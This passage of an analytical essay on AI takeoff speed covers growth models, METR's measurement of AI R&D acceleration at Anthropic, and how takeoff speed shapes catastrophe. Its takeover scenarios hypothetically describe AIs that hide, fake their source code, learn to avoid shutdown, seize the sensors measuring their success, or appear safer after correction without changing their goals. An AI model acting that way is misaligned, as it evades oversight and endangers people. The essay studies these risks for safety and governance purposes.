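Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If human-level AI needed a gain of that size to become superintelligent, even an *r* of 1.2 would give a takeoff of more than six years, which is far from fast by Bostrom's definition. If the first doubling took one month, the same gain would take a little over six months. *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but the length of a takeoff also depends on how long the first doubling takes and how many doublings are needed.

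Economists often use a more detailed version, which Ord sets out. The rate at which efficiency *A* improves is

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>,

where *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work, so that twice as many achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas become harder to find. When the number of computers is fixed and AI does the research, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Without duplication, λ is 1 and *r* is simply 1/β, so an *r* of 1.2 corresponds to a β of about 0.83.

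The assumption that labour is the only input is the most doubtful, because researchers also need computers to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If compute, the computing power available for research, stays fixed, doubling the labour raises research output by only 46 per cent. With an *r* of 1.2, progress then slows, and each doubling takes about 1.22 times as long as the last. Progress speeds up only if *r* is above about 1.8.

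The simple model counts only gains that let more copies of an AI run on the same computers, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". Progress could be faster if AIs also made their successors more intelligent, because a more intelligent researcher may find ideas that any number of ordinary ones would miss. Ord therefore treats the model as something of a lower bound on the speed of progress.

### Why the time around the loop matters

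If *r* stayed at 1.2 and the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over nine years. Mathematicians say that a curve that heads towards infinity at a definite date has a singularity. Nobody expects infinite ability in practice, but some economists' models contain singularities, and their supporters think such curves could fit real progress for a while.

Ord argues that this result depends on treating progress as perfectly smooth. In reality, somebody has to design, train and start using a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can never fall below, say, one month, only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of ability, so the total stays finite, however large the gains.

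Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when infinitely many trips fit into a finite time and ability grows without bound. For the trips to fit, the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If successive trips take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year, an eighth and so on, all of them together take two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, even though the generation time still shrinks towards zero.

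The size of each gain has surprisingly little effect on whether there is a singularity. If the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* of a year, there is no singularity, even if every trip multiplies ability *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. But if the *n*th trip takes slightly less time, 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> of a year, there is a singularity even if that trip adds only 1/*n* to ability.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. This is a good argument against a literal singularity, but progress could still be very fast. If each trip in the earlier example with an *r* of 1.2 produces one doubling and needs at least a month, the acceleration stops after 22 doublings, when the software is about four million times as efficient as at the start. After that, its efficiency still doubles every month. Ord makes the same point with a more modest case, in which AI makes research ten times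 faster without changing the shape of the curve, so the world goes through a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

Ord sketches a path in which progress is exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles into a faster exponential at machine speed, and eventually levels off. It could level off far below perfect intelligence, because the available training data might lack the information an AI needs, or neural networks might be far from the best possible design. A takeoff could therefore be fast and still end at a level that Bostrom would not call strongly superintelligent.

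### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Turchin has argued that an AI could improve itself a great deal even without an explosive loop. Each method of self-improvement, such as better hardware, learning or code, would run into diminishing returns, but moderate gains from several could combine into a mild form of superintelligence. For example, fivefold gains in all three would make the AI 125 times as effective if the gains multiplied. This argument gives more reason to expect that AI could become very capable than that takeoff would be fast, because the hardware gains might take years.

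Work that AI cannot yet do also slows takeoff. As Anthropic's model Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the principle that the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the speed.

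This limit lasts only while people have to do the slow part. If AI later took over the review too, and did it ten times faster, the whole job would go ten times faster. Progress can therefore look slow while bottlenecks remain and then jump when the last one disappears.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The strongest evidence about how the loop works in practice is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

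METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had thus made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. By Grace's measure, this is a discontinuity of about one year, spread over twelve months.

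The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the data. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent acceleration is a measurement error.

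The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its model Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that interpretation much harder to defend. An earlier estimate by Anthropic was about 1.7.

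The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complicated real-world work. This matters for takeoff because AI research includes choosing which questions are worth asking, and that is hard to score with a test.

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on its judgement, particularly about what caused the acceleration.

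### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

New techniques can speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The first of these models came out in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so they better explain the earlier acceleration than the doubling since October 2025.

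Tadepalli's more serious objection concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments rather than for training the final models. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computers, because otherwise they cannot test their extra ideas. Allowing for such an increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent. Tadepalli argues from incentives and a model, without the internal data that METR saw. But if the objection is right, the measurement reflects the combined effect of AI and extra computers, while the growth condition is about what AI could do with a fixed number of computers.

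Researchers must also speed up much more than progress does. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that their labour has to speed up about 10 times for AI ability to improve twice as fast through software alone. Progress also comes from using more compute for training, so algorithms might have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments contribute equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, which is why Cotra's estimate is higher. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

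Other estimates of how much faster researchers would need to work to double overall progress differ widely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed about 5 times faster, and interpreted the timelines model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about 8 times. Anthropic's reasoning at the time implied about 40 times.

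Few direct measurements exist to help choose between these estimates. According to Cotra, Anthropic employees told the company informally that its internal models made them about 12 times as productive. That fits the estimate of 10, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity. A July analysis published by METR (2026) started from an eightfold rise in the amount of code each researcher produced. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time and the new code was as good as the old, a standard economic formula implies that total output rose by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8. That figure excludes any help with tasks other than coding, and Anthropic's models have improved since.

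If Cotra's figure is about right, AI has already multiplied research labour by about ten within a few years, but this has only doubled the pace of progress.

### Claude's share of the research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how companies divide up their compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Campbell (2026) reported the August figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

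Claude's share of the research work doesn't measure how much it speeds research up. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the total effect could be much larger. It could also be smaller, if Claude leads tasks that people would have finished quickly or skipped.

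The change since February is more informative than the level. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This forecast depends on the remaining tasks being not much harder to automate than the first ones. AI usually automates the easiest tasks first, so the last few per cent could take longer than the trend suggests.

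### What the measurements imply about takeoff

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) regards METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

The second conclusion depends on three links in the loop. Better AI has to provide more research labour, more labour has to produce more research even without more computers, and more research has to produce better AI. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had expected, and the third a little stronger. On the second, he argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research while growth in compute has not accelerated, so a shortage of compute cannot be as severe a bottleneck as some economists believe, though it might become one later.

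Tadepalli's objection could undermine this argument. If Anthropic expanded its research compute as its researchers sped up, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what labour could achieve alone. How much compute Anthropic used for experiments before and after October 2025 is therefore one of the most important facts for judging how fast a takeoff could be.

A doubled pace is also compatible with values of *r* on either side of 1. In Ord's terms, AI might have moved progress onto a faster track with the same shape. Acceleration would be good evidence for an *r* above 1 only if it continued without a matching increase in computers. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes compounding more plausible but does not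 establish it.

Ord shows that growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching a singularity. This would be true of a growth rate that rose from 10 per cent a month to 20, then 30, and so on, even though it looks explosive. The choice of measure can also mislead. If an AI made fewer and fewer errors on a fixed set of tasks, it could work for longer and longer between mistakes. That time would become infinite once the AI was perfectly reliable, even if it still could not do anything outside those tasks.

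*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It describes the public evidence about automated AI research as patchy and almost entirely dependent on what companies choose to release. METR's visit provided much better evidence than before, but Anthropic still decided what the public could see.

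By Bostrom's definition, these measurements may describe the period before takeoff, since AI is still worse than people at some parts of research. They also don't show whether the world economy is on Christiano's slow or fast path. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress 2 to 3 times faster, even if progress did not keep accelerating after that. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. If those times fell quickly, it would be a sign that the loop was speeding up.

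## How takeoff speed changes the likely catastrophes

Takeoff speed matters to Turchin and Denkenberger mainly because it affects how many AIs exist when the danger is greatest. They associate a "hard" takeoff with a single AI that gains world domination in weeks or months, and therefore with the dangers of one young AI. They associate a "soft" takeoff with many AIs that develop together over years, which could lead to AI-run states and wars between AIs.

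They also note that this contrast combines two variables, how long the takeoff lasts and how many projects are running at once, and suggest that the number of projects may matter more. Separating the two variables gives four cases.

| | One project far ahead | Several projects close together |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (days to months) | A young AI hides and uses crude weapons, or cooperates until it can take over | Several young AIs compete, and each gains by striking before the others are ready |
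| Slow takeoff (years) | A company or state gradually turns its lead into control of the world | AI-run states, arms races, wars between AIs, gradual loss of human control |

The number of competing AIs depends on whether the leader's head start is longer than the time its AI needs to become unbeatable. If the head start is ten days, an AI that can become unbeatable in three days will win alone, but one that needs three months will have rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger write that many AIs will take off together unless self-improvement is very quick and the leader's head start is large. That claim is too strong, because a slow takeoff can also have a single winner if the head start is long enough.

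### A hundred teams, seven days apart

In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger estimated that around 100 teams were working on general AI. They assumed that all the teams would succeed within two years of each other, at evenly spaced dates, so they would finish about seven days apart. A self-improving AI has to test each new version of itself, so seven days might not be enough to gain a decisive advantage. In that case, several AIs would take off at once, and events would be "highly chaotic".

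The gap could even shrink to hours, because the first launch might provoke rivals to launch their own systems before they were ready. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this with the race to patent the telephone. But a project that lost its lead in time could still have the better system, since rushing a launch would not make a rival's AI more capable.

The 2026 race has far fewer leaders. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), uses figures from the AI Futures Project, which counts three frontier companies and puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. If three companies finished at even intervals over two years, the gap between each and the next would be a year. Over six months, it would be three months. For the gap to be seven days, all three would have to finish within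 two weeks.

None of these averages gives the leader's head start. If the first of 100 teams finishes six months before the second, and the other 98 follow during the next 18 months, the average gap is still about seven days, because it depends only on the number of teams and the time between the first and the last. Even spacing is also unlikely. If the finishing dates followed a bell curve, with 95 per cent inside the two years, teams near the middle would finish about five days apart, and the winner would beat the runner-up by about two months on average.

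The value of a head start also depends on how fast AI is progressing. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In his scenario, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of that range in the last three. When that developer reaches 1, a rival on the same path would be at about 0.93 if it were seven days behind, 0.49 if it were three months behind, and 0.29 if it were six months behind. At the start of the takeoff, the same six-month lag would put the rival only 0.06 behind.

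### Wars between AIs

If several AIs become very powerful at the same time, Turchin and Denkenberger expect them either to share the world peacefully or to fight until one AI or a small group is in control. The conflict could be a cyberwar, an economic war of attrition or a "hot" war, and it could shift between these forms whenever that benefited one side. A hot war would be the most dangerous for people even if no AI targeted them, just as a nuclear war between two superpowers would harm neutral countries through fallout and nuclear winter.

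Friendly AI would protect people only partially. Because a friendly AI cares about people, a hostile AI could hold them hostage by threatening to release a deadly virus unless the friendly AI gave way. Two friendly AIs could also disagree about what is good. For example, one might care only about humans and the other about all living beings. People might do well under either but suffer in a war between them. Turchin and Denkenberger compare such a war to those between Christian countries during the Reformation.

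In a slow takeoff, an AI might merge with an existing state. The state's armed forces might build the AI, or its government might automate departments until AI ran most of them. Such AI-states could inherit the borders and values of today's countries, and presumably their weapons and disputes.

Some researchers expect advanced AIs to negotiate so well that they would merge instead of fighting. One proposal is for AIs to show each other their source code and build a common goal from it. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI could fake its code.

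A bargaining example shows why takeoff speed affects the risk of war. Suppose two AIs have equal chances of winning a war over a world worth 100, and the war would destroy 30 of that value. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 70 = 35 to each, while an equal split is worth 50, so both prefer peace. Now suppose one of them expects its chance of winning to fall to 20 per cent within a month. Fighting later would be worth only 14 to that AI, and its rival could then demand a new division that left it little more. If it cannot trust its rival to keep the original bargain, it does better to fight now, which is worth 35.

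Rapid progress makes such shifts in power larger and more sudden. A slower takeoff leaves more time to check promises and renegotiate, but it also prolongs the period in which a war could start.

### Seven takeover scenarios

In 2021, Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven published scenarios of AI takeover. In a takeover, as they defined it, AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. They found that three variables were enough to distinguish the scenarios: speed, the number of AIs that take over, and the type of misalignment.

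They called a scenario fast if it involved a discontinuity, meaning a sudden jump in capabilities. An AI is "outer misaligned" if its developers trained it towards the wrong objective, such as reducing reported crimes instead of actual crimes. It is "inner misaligned" if it learned a goal other than the one it was trained towards, such as avoiding shutdown.

| Scenario | Speed | Number of AIs | Misalignment | What happens |
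|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner | One AI quickly becomes superintelligent and seizes power |
| Flash economy | Fast | Several | Outer | AIs take over whole industries within months and use up resources that people need |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Several | Outer | People hand over more and more decisions, without any revolt |
| Another alignment failure story | Slow | Several | Outer | AIs seize the sensors that measure their success, and kill or disempower people |
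| Production web | Slow | Several | Outer | AIs maximise production until people run out of water or oxygen |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Several | Inner | AIs behave well until a crisis, when their failures cascade |
| Soft takeoff with one winner | Slow | One | Outer or inner | One AI pulls ahead of its rivals and defeats them |

Turchin and Denkenberger's baseline corresponds to the brain in a box. Clarke and Martin also reported a survey in which AI safety and governance researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among possible routes. On average, they gave 16 per cent to a superintelligence like the brain in a box, 18 per cent to part 1 of "What failure looks like", 16 per cent to part 2, 26 per cent to war and misuse, and 25 per cent to everything else.

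Two slow scenarios thus received about twice as much weight as the classic fast one. The figures do not measure how likely a catastrophe is. They also come from a survey of a small field several years ago, and some respondents' "other" scenarios were variations on the named ones.

In the brain-in-a-box scenario, the AI starts with almost nothing, so it has to be extraordinarily capable to defeat everybody. In the slow scenarios, the AIs already run factories, drones or companies when they revolt, so they need less ability. But these scenarios require people to keep using the AIs for years despite warning signs, which takes strong commercial or military pressure. Evidence that governments respond well to accidents therefore makes the slow scenarios less likely, but it has little bearing on a takeover that is over before anybody can respond.

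Countries have avoided nuclear war since 1945, although each side might sometimes have gained a temporary advantage by striking. But they have kept burning fossil fuels for decades after scientists warned about climate change. AI seems more like climate change if its profits come long before its harms, and more like nuclear weapons if an early disaster makes the danger obvious.

Slow progress gives developers time to correct misbehaviour, but this helps only if the corrections address its cause. If an AI learns only to avoid the misbehaviour its developers notice, each correction can make it look safer without changing its goal. Small disasters could serve as warnings, but they might also weaken institutions, as Sotala feared larger ones would.

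Clarke and Martin invented further scenarios by varying their assumptions. In "Automated war", countries give control of their drones and weapons factories to AIs that represent their operators' goals well. But the AIs are bad at predicting one another, and they commit themselves to arms races and wars that nobody can stop. Correcting each AI's goals separately would not prevent such a war.

### A slow takeoff with one winner

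Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that one project could win even in a slow takeoff. He imagined that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

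The leader would have to stay ahead while everybody else was speeding up too. Kokotajlo suggested that it could do so by hoarding its ideas, since it would benefit from public research as well as private discoveries that nobody else could use. Spies and entrepreneurs had decades to steal ideas from a whole industrial economy, but would have only a few years to steal them from one AI company.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. If a project has 30 private ideas and its rivals discover 10 a year, the rivals need three years to catch up. If they speed up to 100 a year, they need less than four months.

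Faster progress reduces the number of years the leading project needs to be ahead, but not the number of ideas. At the old pace, a 30-year lead was 300 ideas. At ten times that pace, a three-year lead might be enough, but that is also 300 ideas, so the project still has to increase its stock of private ideas tenfold.

If every project shared nothing, the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead. The review compares this with two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, that research helps its rivals just as much, and the leader's lead in time shrinks dramatically.

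A single winner remains possible. Kokotajlo thinks a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably be far enough ahead to win. A company might also take over a powerful government by lobbying it instead of fighting it. But when many projects contribute to progress and share their results, the correction removes the main reason for expecting a single winner.

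### Whether a slower takeoff is safer

Slowing down gives researchers more time to make each AI safe, but people also spend longer living with an AI that may not be safe yet. Gan weighs these effects using a distinction from Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of having an AI of a given level in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable AI with unknown properties, and it grows with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

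The chance of catastrophe per month is approximately

(*h* + *kv*)e<sup>−*S*</sup>,

where *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability and *v* is the speed of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger at every later level. Without safety research, slower progress would add state hazard and leave the total step hazard unchanged, so it would make the world less safe.

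Doubling the time spent at a capability level reduces the total state hazard there only if the average monthly hazard falls by more than half. For example, if an AI at one level carries a state hazard of 2 per cent a month, the total over three months is about 6 percentage points. If developers stay at that level for six months instead, the hazard must average less than 1 per cent a month for the total to be lower.

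Gan assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. At that rate, halving the danger takes about eight months, so research during the three extra months would not offset the hazard they add at that level, and its total would rise by about 4 points. But the extra months would reduce the danger at every later level by about 23 per cent. If the later levels together carried 60 points of hazard, the delay would remove about 14 of them.

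Delay is therefore most valuable early, when the AI in use is still fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead. In Gan's scenario, an extra month adds about 0.2 points of hazard at the beginning of the takeoff and about 60 at the end. His figures imply that a one-month pause with ordinary safety research stops being worthwhile during the sixteenth of the 18 months. People who wait for clear signs of danger before slowing down might wait too long to benefit.

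A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent in this scenario. Gan took both percentages from the AI Futures Project and chose the productivity of safety research to fit them, so the result is not independent evidence for pausing. Nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research avoids. If research on weak AI did not help with more capable AI, an early pause would achieve much less. The 75 per cent is also far above the medians of 5 to 10 per cent that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers, though those surveys concerned different questions.

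A company can also do more safety research without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that takes the extra computing power from the share that would otherwise serve customers. Each new capability still arrives on its original date, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. In a version where the probability starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Much of the benefit attributed to slower progress may therefore come from safety research, though customers would get less service in the meantime.

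Rivals make the calculation harder. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leading country and a follower six months behind, which initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. The leader can therefore pause for more than six months without losing its lead.

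In this scenario the probability of a catastrophe anywhere is 80 per cent if both countries race. It is 29 per cent if the leader pauses for a year while doing safety research, and 27 per cent if both countries do so. But some rules that slow only the leader, including a limit on its monthly risk, raise the global probability even though they lower the leader's own probability of a catastrophe. These rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can reach the same dangerous level with less safety knowledge.

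These figures assume that the first country to complete its takeoff ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening to stop it. Under that assumption, the probability after a two-year pause by both countries is 7 per cent. If the second country's AI instead continues to its own final level and remains dangerous, the probability after the same pause is 79 per cent. We therefore can't conclude from this model that a slower takeoff is safer without knowing what the first country would do about everyone else.

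### Six steps from intelligence to catastrophe

Even a very fast gain in intelligence might not cause a fast catastrophe. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes the path from one to the other in six steps, where "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It already knows enough to carry out its plan, or it lacks some of the knowledge.
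3. If it lacks knowledge, it acquires it quickly or slowly.
4. It turns its knowledge into control over the world, quickly or slowly.
5. Its knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
6. It misuses this ability quickly, misuses it eventually, or never does.

A catastrophe happens fast if the AI has the necessary knowledge or acquires it quickly, gains control quickly and misuses its power quickly. Luuk describes three typical routes. In "Disaster waiting to happen", the AI only has to get past a weak barrier to reach something that can already cause a catastrophe. In a digital escalation, the AI can learn and gain control entirely through computers. If the AI has to invent new physical technology, it needs experiments, which take too long for a fast catastrophe.

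A formula shows how much intelligence helps with this search. Suppose an AI chooses the most useful available experiment with probability β and otherwise picks one at random, and a fraction *r* of the experiments are useful. Its chance of picking a useful one is

β + (1 − β)*r*.

If one experiment in ten is useful, an AI with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91 per cent of the time and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19 per cent of the time, so the first makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful experiments become rarer, but never exceeds ninefold (0.9/0.1). In Luuk's simulations, an AI that chose experiments perfectly still took about 95 times as long in a physical domain as in a digital one, mainly because each test took 100 times as long.

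Required approvals slow down a superintelligence proportionally more than an ordinary agent, because the ordinary agent already spends much of its time on useless tests. Adding approvals to the digital simulation reduced a very intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk therefore recommends restricting what AI systems can do and which secrets they can access.

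The limit on the benefit of intelligence follows largely from the model's assumptions. The nine-fold ceiling is the ratio of the two chosen values of β, and it rises to 100-fold or 1,000-fold when the weaker agent is less capable. The model also uses the same time per test for every agent, but a superintelligence might design more informative experiments, run thousands at once or replace some with computer simulations. It would still need physical experiments, but it could get answers sooner.

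The main reply is that many dangerous actions don't require slow experiments. Luuk concedes that the argument is weaker in purely digital domains. Much of AI research is digital, as are cyberattacks and persuasion. A young AI that provoked a nuclear war would be using weapons people had already built, which is the "Disaster waiting to happen" route. The six steps are enough for a fast catastrophe, but a catastrophe could also happen without all of them. If the AI needed a year of laboratory work, the delay would make people safer only if they noticed what it was doing and could stop it.

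### Slow institutions

The effects of AI also depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of social transformation. For example, AI may make drug discovery much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan had already described AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025).

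If they are right, even a takeoff that looks fast inside an AI company could look slow from outside. People would have more time to notice problems, and an AI could not quickly gain control of hospitals, factories and armies that had not adopted it. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI research is close to running itself. They report that in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They also see a growing gap between how well agents do this work and how well they do tasks with answers that are easy to check. They still take the possibility seriously and keep testing for it.

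The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that superintelligent AI could bring changes far beyond those of earlier technologies. That objection assumes superintelligence, but slow institutions protect us imperfectly even against less capable systems. The approval process that delays a hospital's use of a new drug would not delay a terrorist releasing a virus, and an AI can break into a computer network without the owner adopting it first. Defenders, however, often have to work through these institutions, as the slow spread of the PHP repair showed.

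Slow adaptation could also help one project win. A reader of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* pointed out that if AI research speeds up but spying and leaks do not, the leader can hoard more ideas before anyone copies them. Kokotajlo agreed this would matter, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the tendency of leads to shrink. Governments that could not keep up would also find it harder to restrain the leader.

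The argument that institutions adopt AI slowly is therefore strongest for catastrophes that require wide adoption, such as the gradual handover of decisions in part 1 of "What failure looks like". Even there, competition could force organisations to adopt AI before they know how to supervise it. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues call for serious institutional reform and more work on resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

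## Whether capability is one scale or several

Ranking AI systems by capability level requires assuming that their abilities rise together, so that one number can represent them all. If so, an AI system that beats another at mathematics will usually also be better at programming, biology and persuasion. Ranking risks by capability level also requires assuming that an AI's abilities largely determine the harm it can do. Turchin and Denkenberger make both assumptions when they arrange narrow, young and mature AI in order of power and assign different catastrophes to each level.

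### Uneven abilities

AI systems often do well at one task and badly at another that looks no harder, a pattern researchers call "jagged" intelligence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that seemed similar.

Systems with the same average score can pose different risks. Suppose two systems take tests in virology, programming and recognising when they don't know an answer. One scores 50 on all three. The other scores 90 in virology, 50 in programming and 10 in recognising when it doesn't know. Both average 50, so a scale based on the average would rate them as equally capable, but the second is much more useful to a bioterrorist and much more likely to mislead a hospital. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) warn in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing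 Progress on the Path to AGI* that the order in which an AI acquires its skills may matter for safety, for example if it becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

One weak ability can also hold back many strong ones. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that a system has to get each step right about 97 per cent of the time to complete a 20-step task half the time. With 99.9 per cent reliability per step, it would succeed 98 per cent of the time. A small gain in reliability could therefore suddenly make long plans feasible, including dangerous ones, while scores on short tasks hardly change.

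Nobody can yet predict where the gaps in a model's abilities will be. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) investigates this with an artificial two-step task. The first step adds up numbers from a board of records, and the second uses one of the sums, together with the history of earlier boards, to predict what comes next. A network that learned the second step acquired only a patchy version of the first, which explained part of its uneven performance. The researchers could trace this because they had designed the task and knew which steps it needed, but people rarely know this about the tasks a large language model performs.

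### The dispute over "narrow" and "general"

A chess program is plainly narrow. Language models are harder to classify, because developers first train them only to predict text. Some people call them narrow for that reason. Aguirre replies that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the resulting models are surprisingly general.

Definitions of AGI differ just as much. Morris and colleagues compare nine. Under one, the chatbots of 2023 already qualified because they could discuss almost any topic and handle many kinds of task. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Aguirre mentions leaked documents about a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion, a threshold that depends on sales as well as ability.

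In 2026, a commentary in *Nature* declared that AGI had arrived. It applied the standard people use to recognise general intelligence in each other, which does not require perfection. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the claim depends on functionalism, a theory that identifies minds by what they do rather than what they are made of. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, criticises the whole concept of AGI, which its subtitle calls "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". A safety law that covered only "AGI" could distort governance, for example, because developers could avoid it by disputing the definition, and it would not cover dangerous narrow systems.

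Still, the distinction between narrow and general systems is useful for testing. A chess program may find moves that nobody expected, but it will only play chess. Aguirre argues that nobody can predict the range of things a general system might do, so testers cannot list in advance everything they should check. Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme misses this difference because it counts both a Go program and a chatbot that can discuss any subject as narrow unless they improve themselves.

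### Autonomy at any level of ability

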